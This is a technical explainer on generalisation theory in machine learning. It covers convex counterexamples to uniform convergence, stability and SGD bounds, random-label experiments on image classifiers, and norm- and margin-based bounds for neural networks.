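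The problem belongs to stochastic convex optimisation. The learner chooses a vector w from the unit ball in d dimensions, the set of vectors of length at most 1. Each example z defines a loss ℓ(w, z) that is convex in w, so a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The loss is also 1-Lipschitz, so moving w by some distance changes the loss by at most that distance. As before, R̂(w) and R(w) are the training and test error. The learner uses n examples to find a w whose test error is close to the minimum over the ball.

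Linear prediction with a convex loss fits this description, with w as the weight vector. Its loss depends on w only through w·x, and uniform convergence holds on the ball in any dimension if the inputs have bounded length. The counterexample uses a loss that depends on w in a more complicated way.

### A coordinate that the sample never reveals

Suppose the task is to find the centre of a cloud of points when each observation has missing coordinates. An example consists of a point x and a list α of d zeros and ones, where αᵢ = 1 means that the example reveals coordinate i. The loss is the distance from w to x, measured on the revealed coordinates only:

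ℓ(w; x, α) = √( Σ αᵢ (wᵢ − xᵢ)² )

Let x always be the origin, and let a fair coin toss determine each αᵢ. The best choice of w is the origin, which has zero loss on every example. Here is a possible sample with n = 3 and d = 8.

| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed by example 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Revealed by example 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
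| Revealed by example 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No training example reveals coordinate 2, so the vector e₂, which has a 1 in that coordinate and zeros elsewhere, has a training error of 0. A fresh example reveals coordinate 2 with probability one half, and the loss of e₂ is then 1, so its test error is one half.

Samples like this are common. A given coordinate stays hidden in all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so with three examples and eight coordinates the chance of at least one hidden coordinate is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66%. With d = 2ⁿ the chance is above 63% for every n, and with 10 examples and 10,000 coordinates it is above 99.99%. In infinitely many dimensions, some coordinate stays hidden with probability one, however large the sample. Some vector's test error then exceeds its training error by at least one half, so one-sided bounds fail as well as two-sided ones. Shrinking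 the ball to radius r does not restore uniform convergence, because a vector of length r along the hidden coordinate has a gap of r/2 for every n.

Empirical risk minimisation could still succeed here by luck, because the origin also has zero training error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues removed this possibility by adding a small term to the loss in the infinite-dimensional version:

0.01 × Σ 2⁻ⁱ (wᵢ − 1)²

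The training error now has a unique minimiser. Only the added term depends on a hidden coordinate, and it is smallest when wᵢ = 1. Without the restriction to the ball, the minimiser would have a coordinate equal to 1 and so a length of at least 1. Within the ball, it must therefore lie on the surface, with length exactly 1. A fresh example reveals each coordinate with probability one half, so the expected squared length of the revealed part is one half. The expected length is at least as large, because a number between 0 and 1 never exceeds its square root. The minimiser thus has a test error of at least 0.5, compared with 0.01 at the origin.

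### Stability in place of uniform convergence

Adding a penalty on the length of w makes the problem learnable. Regularised minimisation chooses the w that minimises R̂(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². In the modified example, the index i of the first hidden coordinate is typically near 2ⁿ, where the example's added term is so weak that even a small penalty keeps wᵢ almost at zero. The general proof uses stability and covers every distribution and every convex 1-Lipschitz loss.

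*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defined the version of stability that later work uses most. An algorithm has uniform stability β if, for every sample, removing any one example changes the output's loss at every possible z by at most β. Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β.

Uniform stability limits the expected generalisation gap by a short argument. Write A(S) for the output on the sample S, let z′ be a fresh example, and let Sⁱ be the sample with z′ in place of zᵢ. The expected test error is E[ℓ(A(S), z′)], and the expected training error is the average over i of E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)]. Since zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from the same distribution, exchanging their names leaves every expectation unchanged, and E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)] equals E[ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z′)]. Subtracting gives

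E[R − R̂] = average over i of E[ ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z′) ] ≤ 2β

Both losses on the right are evaluated at the same point z′, and the two training sets differ in one example. The size of the hypothesis class does not appear.

We still have to show that regularised minimisation is stable. Let w and v be the regularised minimisers for S and Sⁱ, and let D be the distance between them.

1. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards, so moving from w to v raises the objective for S by at least (λ/2)D².
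2. The same move cannot raise the objective for Sⁱ, because v minimises it.
3. The two objectives differ only in the loss of one example, divided by n. Each of the two losses involved changes by at most D during the move, so the objective for S rises by at most 2D/n.

Combining the first and third steps gives D ≤ 4/(λn). Since the loss is 1-Lipschitz, replacing one example changes the loss at any point by at most 4/(λn), which also bounds the expected gap. The penalty itself costs at most λ/2, its largest value on the ball. The expected test error therefore exceeds the minimum by at most

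λ/2 + 4/(λn)

which is smallest at λ = √(8/n), where it equals √(8/n). For n = 10,000 this is 0.028, in ten dimensions or in infinitely many.

The penalty works without confining the search to a smaller class on which uniform convergence holds, which is how norm bounds work for linear classifiers. It adds the same amount to the training and test objectives, so the vector along the hidden coordinate still has a gap of one half between them. A limit on the length of w, set in advance, cannot replace the penalty. In the missing-coordinate problem, the limit has to shrink to 0 as n grows if every x is the origin, but approach 1 if every x is e₁. A single schedule for λ works for both distributions.

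The bound above concerns the expected error. Bousquet and Elisseeff also proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + 2β + (4nβ + M) √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where M is the largest possible loss. This works well when β is of order 1/n, as it is for a fixed λ. With λ of order 1/√n, however, β is also of order 1/√n, and the last term does not shrink as n grows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead used Markov's inequality, which is valid but weak: a 95% guarantee costs a factor of 20.

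Uniform stability is a strong condition, whereas the leave-one-out bounds for nearest-neighbour rules require only stability on average. With the 0–1 loss of classification, β can only be 0 or 1, so Bousquet and Elisseeff replaced that loss with a smoother one based on the margin. Because β is a worst case over all samples, it has the same value for true labels as for random ones.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a problem with bounded losses is learnable exactly when some algorithm is stable, in a suitable average sense, and has a training error that approaches the minimum as n grows. Vapnik had earlier argued that learning by empirical risk minimisation requires one-sided uniform convergence, except in trivial cases where one predictor in the class beats all the others on every example. Convex problems with a strongly curved loss can lack both uniform convergence and such a predictor,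 yet plain empirical risk minimisation still learns them. Vapnik's theorem does not cover these problems because it assumes a stricter form of consistency.

### One pass of stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) learns the same problems without a penalty. It starts at the origin and uses each example once. At step t it computes the gradient gₜ of the loss on example zₜ at wₜ, subtracts ηgₜ from wₜ, and moves the result to the nearest point of the ball if it falls outside. It outputs the average of w₁ to wₙ.

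Let w* be the vector with the lowest test error. Returning to the ball never increases the distance to w*, and the gradient has length at most 1, so

‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2η gₜ·(wₜ − w*) + η²

The vector wₜ depends only on earlier examples, so zₜ is independent of it. By convexity, the expected value of gₜ·(wₜ − w*) is then at least the expected excess risk R(wₜ) − R(w*). When we sum over the n steps, all the squared distances cancel except the first, which is at most 1, and the last, which is not negative. The average expected excess risk is therefore at most 1/(2ηn) + η/2, which equals 1/√n when η = 1/√n. By convexity, the same bound holds for the average of the vectors wₜ. For n = 10,000 the bound is 0.01, again in any dimension.

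Training error plays no part in this proof, and it can be misleading. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) gives convex problems in which one-pass SGD reaches a low test error while its training error exceeds the minimum by an amount that does not shrink with n. The gap between training and test error is large because the training error is too high. Any bound on the test error that adds the absolute gap to the training error is therefore useless for these problems, although SGD learns at the best possible rate.

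The argument from fresh examples works only for the first pass, because wₜ already depends on every example when the second begins. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) proved in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that with step size 1/√n, which is optimal for one pass, the excess test error can reach a constant by the end of the second pass. Stability bounds are ineffective during the first pass but become tight after the second.

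### How many examples a minimiser needs

For 10,000 examples, the missing-coordinate construction needs about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ dimensions. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced this to 60,000 by replacing the coordinate axes with a set of 2^(d/6) unit vectors in d dimensions, no two of which have an inner product above 1/2. Each example selects a random half V of this set, and the loss is the larger of 1/2 and the greatest value of w·v over v in V. If n is at most d/6, then with probability above 1/2 some vector in the set is in none of the selected halves. Its training error is 1/2, the lowest possible, but its test error is 3/4. Feldman obtained the same linear dependence on dimension for smooth losses, and even with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates.

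He also showed that uniform convergence to accuracy ε takes on the order of d/ε² examples, and that some empirical minimisers need at least d/ε + 1/ε². Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that this smaller number is enough for every empirical minimiser, up to a logarithmic factor. They explain the intuition with coin tosses. It takes about 1/ε² tosses to tell a coin with bias ½ + ε from one with bias ½ − ε, but only about 1/ε to tell bias ε from bias 2ε. Convexity makes comparing a bad vector with the best one resemble the second task.

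The table compares the three orders of magnitude for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Requirement | Order of n | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence over the ball | d/ε² | 10,000,000 |
| Success of every empirical minimiser | d/ε + 1/ε² | 110,000 |
| Success of one-pass SGD or regularised minimisation | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

Even an arbitrary minimiser thus does better than uniform convergence would suggest. In Feldman's example, the origin is a good minimiser, and he left open whether all minimisers could fail in so few dimensions. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that they can, using a problem in 6n dimensions whose unique minimiser overfits. Part of the weight vector records which examples occurred, and a convex term in the loss uses this record to push the rest towards a direction missing from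 the sample. Every vector whose training error is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum also overfits, whereas in the 2010 example only an exponentially precise minimiser was certain to fail.

Ordinary gradient descent, which uses the whole sample at every step, can find such bad solutions. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, showed that it may overfit when run for as many steps as SGD needs, though their example required a dimension exponential in n. Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced the required dimension to linear in n and found that, with common settings, gradient descent can do as badly as the worst empirical minimiser. Taking about n² steps of order n^(−3/2) makes the algorithm stable and restores the 1/√n rate. For n = 10,000, this requires roughly 10¹²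 gradient computations, compared with 10⁴ for one pass of SGD.

These are worst-case results, with the loss and distribution designed to make a method fail. Burla and Livni note that their theorem shows only that a bad convex problem exists. Such theorems do not explain why a particular neural network, whose loss is not convex in its weights, does well on a particular dataset after many passes. Uniform convergence can also become useful again when the problem has more structure. *Thinking Outside the Ball* (Amir, Livni and Srebro, 2022) proved that, for losses that depend on w through a single linear function, gradient descent with early stopping needs only about 1/ε² examples and 1/ε² steps. The proof uses uniform convergence on a ball whose position depends on the distribution, because a fixed norm ball would give a worse rate.

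### Classification with many labels

Uniform convergence can also fail for learnable problems in ordinary classification if there are enough labels. Suppose each predictor in a class corresponds to a set A of inputs, where either A or its complement is finite. The predictor labels every input in A "A" and every other input "none". If some member of the class generates the labels, a single example from A identifies the right predictor. If every example is labelled "none", the learner predicts "none" everywhere. It then errs only on inputs in A, which must be rare since the sample contained no such inputs. With 10,000 examples, its test error is at most 0.0003 with probability 95%.

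Another learner could take A to be every input outside the same sample. Its training error is also zero, but if "none" is always the correct label and the inputs are spread thinly over a very large set, its test error is close to 1. The class is therefore learnable by one empirical minimiser and not by another, and it does not have uniform convergence.

Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013) proved in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* that such classes exist when the number of labels is infinite. With k labels, a good and a bad minimiser can need sample sizes that differ by a factor of order ln k. The sample size that the worst minimiser needs depends on the graph dimension, a generalisation of the VC dimension. Minimisers that predict only labels seen in the sample do better. Up to logarithmic factors, their sample size depends on the Natarajan dimension, another generalisation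 of the VC dimension, which is never larger than the graph dimension and can be much smaller.

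## Image classifiers that fit random labels

Uniform-convergence bounds become vacuous for neural networks on ordinary photographs, whereas theorists designed the convex counterexamples to make a method fail. A feed-forward network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of outputs from earlier layers, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The most common function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the multipliers in these sums and the constants, and both count as weights here.

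### Counting weights against images

For ReLU networks with W weights and L layers, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest possible VC dimension d satisfies

c · WL log(W/L) ≤ d ≤ C · WL log W

for some constants c and C. Unless a network has nearly as many layers as weights, the two sides are of the same order, and the VC dimension can far exceed the number of weights.

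This is possible because one real-valued weight can store many binary digits. The proof of the lower bound constructs a network that uses this fact. Suppose the first layer stores 1,000 ten-digit binary numbers, and each input specifies one number and one digit position. The first layer selects the number, and the later layers strip off its digits and output the requested one. With a suitable choice of digits, the network can produce any labelling of the 10,000 possible inputs. The simplest version of the construction needs only 1,322 weights, in 53 layers.

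CIFAR-10, a standard test set for image classifiers, contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The training set has 50,000 of these photographs. A small version of Google's Inception network for this task has 1,649,402 weights, or 33 per training image. With 50,000 examples, the VC formula that Burges gives exceeds 1, and is therefore vacuous, once the VC dimension d passes about 18,700. Even if the network's VC dimension were no larger than its number of weights, it would take about 4.4 million training images to bring the formula's value below 1.

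The lower bound holds for a specially designed architecture, so it does not prove that Inception's VC dimension is this large. Experiments give more direct evidence.

### Wider networks that did not overfit

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) found that enlarging a network can reduce its test error even after it is large enough to fit its training data, whereas the classical account predicts more overfitting. The experiments used ReLU networks with one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output), trained without explicit regularisation on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), with the images shrunk to 100 pixels. On MNIST, 32 hidden units, or about 3,500 weights, were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as the networks grew wider, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training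 examples.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether test error falls with width only because wider networks can represent better predictors. They trained a very small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and changed every label that disagreed with its predictions. Any network at least that wide could then represent the labels exactly, so its approximation error was zero. With 2,000 training examples, test error still fell as width increased beyond the width at which training error reached zero. The improvement must therefore have come from the estimation error, which should grow with width if network size controls capacity. Test error also kept falling after they replaced 5% of the labels with random ones.

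They point out that most weight settings with zero training error would overfit badly in a large network, so the training algorithm must tend to find better ones. They propose that it implicitly keeps some measure of complexity small, perhaps a norm of the weights. Replacing SGD with a method that uses the whole sample at every step gave almost identical results, which suggests that the effect does not depend on SGD's randomness.

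### The randomisation test

The width experiments are evidence against network size as a measure of capacity, but they don't rule out other measures. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, devised a test that applies to many measures at once. They made a copy of the training data and replaced each label in it with a random class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They then trained the same network with the same settings on both versions. No method trained on the randomised version can do better than chance on new data, which means a test accuracy of about 10% for ten classes.

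The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for networks trained without explicit regularisation. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) connect each unit to every unit in the next layer. Batch normalisation rescales the outputs of each layer during training.

| Network | Weights | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
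|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100% | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Every network fitted the random labels almost perfectly. On the true labels, the number of weights was a poor predictor of the generalisation gap. The MLP with one hidden layer had the fewest weights but the largest gap, 49 points compared with 14 for Inception.

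The networks took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long to fit random labels as to fit the true ones, according to LawrenceC's April 2026 essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. A reply to the essay says the results would have favoured VC theory if random labels had needed 100 times as many steps, or if the networks had been unable to fit them at all.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised the images. They shuffled the pixels of every image in the same random way, shuffled each image differently, or replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The networks still fitted the training data. With noise images, training error began to fall sooner than with random labels on real photographs. The researchers suggest that noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same class, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

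In a further experiment, each label was corrupted with some probability between 0 and 1. Training error reached zero at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as that probability increased. The networks therefore learned from the remaining correct labels and memorised the wrong ones. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule behaves similarly.

The result also held on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, although nobody had adjusted the training settings for them. The same network, trained on the true labels without regularisation, reached 59.80% test accuracy, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

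### Turning off the regularisers

The classical theory could still explain generalisation if the regularisers that practitioners normally add confine training to a smaller class with a useful bound. Zhang and colleagues switched off three common regularisers. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, and dropout disables randomly chosen units during training. The ImageNet results on true labels were as follows.

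| Data augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| on | off | off | 92.33% | 72.95% |
| off | off | on | 90.60% | 67.18% |
| off | off | off | 99.53% | 59.80% |

Losing 18 points on ImageNet is serious in practice, but the unregularised network is still far above chance. On CIFAR-10, removing random cropping and weight decay lowered Inception's accuracy by only 3.3 points, from 89.05% to 85.75%. Changing the architecture made a much larger difference, with a gap of 35 points between the one-layer MLP and Inception. Stopping training early could have raised the unregularised ImageNet result to 63.16%, but it gave no benefit on CIFAR-10.

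The regularisers also failed to prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still reached 91.18% training accuracy on random labels. On CIFAR-10, Inception and the MLPs fitted random labels perfectly with weight decay, though AlexNet failed to converge. "Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalisation error. The AlexNet exception limits this conclusion, since the experiments cover only ordinary settings and a strong enough penalty must stop a network from fitting random labels.

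### A two-layer network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a very simple network can fit any labelling of n distinct inputs in d dimensions, using 2n + d weights. (From here on d is the dimension of the inputs again.) The network computes

f(x) = Σ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0)

with n hidden units that all share the same weight vector a.

1. Choose a so that the n numbers a·xᵢ are all different. Almost any direction works, because the inputs are distinct. Number the inputs in increasing order of a·xᵢ.
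2. Choose the thresholds so that b₁ < a·x₁ < b₂ < a·x₂ < … < bₙ < a·xₙ. On input xᵢ, only the first i hidden units then have a nonzero output.
3. Choose w₁ so that f(x₁) equals the first label. Then choose w₂ so that f(x₂) equals the second label, and continue. The weight wᵢ does not affect the earlier outputs, and it multiplies a positive number at xᵢ, so there is always a solution.

Suppose the projections a·xᵢ are 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, 0 and 1. At the first input, 0.5w₁ = 1 gives w₁ = 2. At the second, 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂ = 0 gives w₂ = −6. At the third, 2.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 6 + 0.5w₃ = 1 gives w₃ = 10.

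The weights consist of the d entries of the vector a, n thresholds and n output weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiments the images were cropped to 28 × 28 pixels with three colour channels, so d = 2,352 and the total is 102,352 weights. Inception has 16 times as many. The network in the proof has one very wide layer, but a deeper version with k layers needs only about n/k units per layer.

The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. A training algorithm might still never find them, so the argument relies more on the experiments with SGD.

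### What the experiment rules out

The random-label run nearly measures Rademacher complexity. If the ten classes are split into two groups of five, labelled +1 and −1, random class labels become fair coin tosses, and a network that reproduces every label matches every toss. Rademacher complexity is an average over all sequences of tosses and a run uses only one, but at this sample size the difference is small. Changing one example or its toss changes the best possible agreement by at most 2/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality the agreement in a single draw exceeds the average by t or more with probability at most exp(−nt²/2). For n = 50,000, one perfect run therefore implies a complexity of at least 0.989, with 95% confidence. The Rademacher bound then adds nearly 2 to the training error.

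The VC dimension must also be large. By Sauer's lemma, a class that can produce more than half of all labellings of n points shatters some set of about n/2 of those points. If the network can fit most random labellings of the 50,000 images, its VC dimension is at least about 25,000, above the 18,700 at which the bound becomes vacuous.

Counting only the predictors that training can reach does not help. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) defines the effective capacity of a training procedure as the set of predictors it can produce from some dataset. This smaller set still contains the networks that fit random labels, because SGD produced them.

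The argument extends to measures that nobody has yet proposed. Suppose a bound on the generalisation gap depends only on the architecture, the training procedure, the images and the sample size. All of these are the same in the two runs, so the bound is too. Inception has a gap of 0.90 on random labels, so a valid bound must be at least 0.90 in both runs, although the gap on the true labels is 0.14. A sharper proof can lower the bound below 0.90 only if it uses the labels or something that depends on them. Adding training error does not help, because it is zero in both runs. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, conclude that we could learn "nothing at all" about test performance from training performance.

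Uniform stability fails for the same reason. Its constant β is the same for true labels as for random ones, so if the expected gap on random labels is 0.90, the stability bound of 2β must be at least 0.90 for true labels too. Zhang and colleagues think this is why an earlier stability analysis of SGD by Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer allowed only a few passes over the data for non-convex problems. Hardt and Recht co-wrote both papers.

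The argument does not apply to weaker forms of stability, which average over the data, but these have been hard to use. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) illustrates the difference between worst-case and average stability on a small artificial dataset, where the point with the worst stability usually lies far from any observed data. The paper computes bounds that avoid this problem, although they become looser as networks get deeper.

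### Bounds that can differ between the two runs

LawrenceC's sequel, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, points out that Zhang and colleagues showed only that networks overfit on some datasets. This does not rule out a bound that depends on the particular network that training produced. Such a bound might be small for a network with small weights or a large margin, and large for one that had memorised its labels.

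A bound can also depend on the distribution of the data. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) bounds the gap by a quantity that grows exponentially with the Rényi entropy of the data, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. If each image has one correct label, replacing it with one of ten equally likely labels adds ln 10 to the entropy, which multiplies the exponential of the entropy by ten. So the bound rises when the labels become random, as it should, even though the network is unchanged.

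Textbooks already contained another kind of bound that passes the test. Before seeing the data, assign each predictor h in a countable class a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each predictor with failure probability δP(h) instead of δ. By the union bound, the total failure probability is at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every h satisfies

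R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The guarantee holds for every predictor in the class at once, but its size varies between predictors. If h can be described in C bits using a code fixed in advance, P(h) can be 2⁻ᶜ. With 50,000 examples, the bound then adds 0.08 for a 1,000-bit description and 0.26 for a 10,000-bit description.

There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the training images, so a network that reproduces a typical random labelling needs a description of about 166,000 bits. The bound then adds 1.07 to the training error, which makes it vacuous. A network trained on true labels might have a much shorter description, so its bound could be small even though the class and the algorithm are the same.

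A commenter on LawrenceC's first essay objected that theorists in 2016 already had tools that avoid the problem, since the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, covers non-uniform learning and PAC-Bayes bounds. On the commenter's reading, the experiment shows only that SGD implicitly prefers some predictors to others, and that theorists have yet to find the right measure of this preference. The logic is sound and limits what the experiment can refute, but it does not identify a measure that is small for trained networks, and without one there is no useful bound. LawrenceC concedes in the essay that its title exaggerates, and within days softened the verdict on deep learning theory in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, mainly because of work on very wide and very deep networks.

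In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) takes the objection further and argues that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. Part of his evidence is that a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model that puts a probability distribution on functions, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still predicts reasonably well. For both the Gaussian process and a neural network, the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training data before fitting, falls as more labels become random. This probability depends on the labels and corresponds directly to a PAC-Bayes bound. On Wilson's view, a learner can generalise with a very flexible class as long as it is biased towards simple predictors within that class.

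In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) dispute the appeal to simplicity. Classical theorems link good generalisation to the simplicity of a class. Many newer explanations rely on a property of a single predictor, such as a low norm or a short description, which they call simplicity without a theorem connecting it to test error. The weighted bound above is such a theorem, but it holds for any choice of P, and any predictor, even one that memorises noise, has a short description under some code. The guarantee comes from fixing the code before seeing the data, and the bound is small only if that code suits the problem.

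### How training on real labels differs

A network that can memorise its data need not do so when the labels follow a pattern. Arpit and colleagues trained an MLP for a single pass over the data from 100 different random starting points, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time. When they replaced the images with noise, the examples differed in difficulty no more than would be expected by chance. If a network were only memorising, all examples should be about equally hard to learn, so the result suggests that networks trained on real data use patterns that many examples share.

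They also trained networks on datasets with random labels on 20% to 80% of the examples. Accuracy on clean held-out data peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as it memorised the random labels. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey of later work, explains that networks learn the correct labels first because the gradients from correctly labelled examples of one class point in similar directions and add up, while those from mislabelled examples partly cancel.

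As the number of training examples grew, the time needed to reach 100% training accuracy increased substantially for noise but much less for real data, where new examples mostly repeat patterns that the network has already learned. Dropout slowed memorisation of random labels without much loss of accuracy on real ones. A regulariser that does not prevent memorisation may therefore still affect how quickly it happens, which qualifies the earlier findings about regularisation.

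Arpit and colleagues measured the complexity of a learned predictor by counting how many images have an adversarial example within a small fixed distance. The share was higher for networks trained on noise than for networks trained on real data, whereas VC dimension is the same for both. It also rose sharply when a network moved from learning patterns to memorising labels. But no theorem in the paper connects this measure to test error, and Arpit and colleagues say it is still unclear why networks that can fit noise find solutions that generalise. They agree that measures of capacity that ignore the data are unlikely to explain it.

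Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) republished the original paper as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, with a new conclusion and a short survey of later work. They softened their claim that the findings "rule out" several traditional approaches, writing instead that they "pose a challenge". They survey attempts at tighter bounds, studies of implicit regularisation, and work on double descent, but find no complete mathematical account. In the new conclusion, they infer that whatever makes networks easy to train cannot be what makes them generalise, because optimisation remains easy on random labels, where generalisation is impossible.

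## Norm and margin bounds measured on kernel machines and trained networks

The oldest bounds that depend on the trained network use the size of its weights and the margin, which is how far the score for the right class exceeds the best score for a wrong one. Under these bounds, a network with small weights and large margins counts as simple, however many weights it has.

### From the number of weights to their size

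A linear classifier with labels +1 and −1 has score w·x, and its margin on an example is y(w·x). Suppose every input has length at most r and every weight vector has length at most Λ. The derivation replaces the 0–1 loss with the ramp loss, which is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, 0 when it is at least γ, and falls linearly in between. The ramp loss is never below the 0–1 loss, so an upper bound on its expected value also bounds the test error.

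1. The ramp loss lies between 0 and 1. By the Rademacher bound, its expected value exceeds its training average by at most 2C + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where C is the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses.
2. The ramp has slope at most 1/γ, so by a standard contraction lemma C is at most 1/γ times the complexity of the scores w·x.
3. For given random signs σᵢ, the best w has length Λ and points along the sum Σσᵢxᵢ. The complexity of the scores is therefore (Λ/n) E‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖. The signs are independent, so the cross terms average to zero and E‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖² = Σ‖xᵢ‖² ≤ nr². The complexity is thus at most Λr/√n.

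Write R̂_γ(w) for the share of training examples with a margin below γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w of length at most Λ satisfies

R(w) ≤ R̂_γ(w) + 2Λr/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions. If r = 1, Λ/γ = 5 and n = 10,000, the last two terms add 0.11 to the share of training points with small margins. The ratio γ/Λ is a distance in input space, here 0.2, and every training point with margin γ lies at least that far from the boundary. If this distance shrinks to 0.02 while r and n stay the same, the bound is vacuous.

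The ratio matters because the margin alone is meaningless, as doubling w doubles every margin without changing any prediction. Nagarajan points out that a bound that divided by the margin but ignored the weights would be invalid, since rescaling the weights could make it arbitrarily small.

Peter Bartlett extended the idea to neural networks with one hidden layer in a 1996 conference paper and a fuller 1998 version. He limited the sum of the absolute values of the weights entering each unit, so he did not need to limit the number of units. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, worked out which other limits have this effect. A separate limit on each unit gives a size-independent bound only if it applies to the sum of absolute values. A single limit on the sum of |weight|^p over the whole network gives one only for p ≤ 2.

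For p = 2, the norm used for each layer is the Frobenius norm ‖Wᵢ‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) gives a capacity proportional to the product of 4‖Wᵢ‖_F² over the layers, divided by γ². The bound depends on √(capacity/n), so for five layers the fours alone multiply it by √(4⁵) = 32.

### Spectral norms

The Frobenius norm overstates how much a layer can amplify its input. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen any vector, and it can be much smaller than the Frobenius norm. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of independent random weights with variance 1/1,024 has a Frobenius norm of about 32 but a spectral norm of about 2. Over five such layers, the product of the Frobenius norms is about 34 million, while the product of the spectral norms is about 32.

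Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound based on the smaller product. For a ReLU network with L layers and inputs of length at most r, it has the following form, leaving out constants, logarithms and a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n):

R(f) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + (r/(γ√n)) · (s₁s₂⋯s_L) · ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

Here sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so moving the input moves the output by at most s₁s₂⋯s_L times as much. A training point with margin γ therefore keeps its predicted label under any change to the input shorter than γ/(2s₁s₂⋯s_L). The product divided by γ corresponds to Λ/γ in the linear case.

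The last factor measures how far the weights are from a reference network chosen before seeing the data. For layer i, bᵢ is the sum over units of the distance between each unit's incoming weights and those of the same unit in the reference. The reference can be all zeros, the random initial weights, or, for networks whose layers start close to the identity map, the identity. The number of layers and units affects the bound only through these sums and a logarithm.

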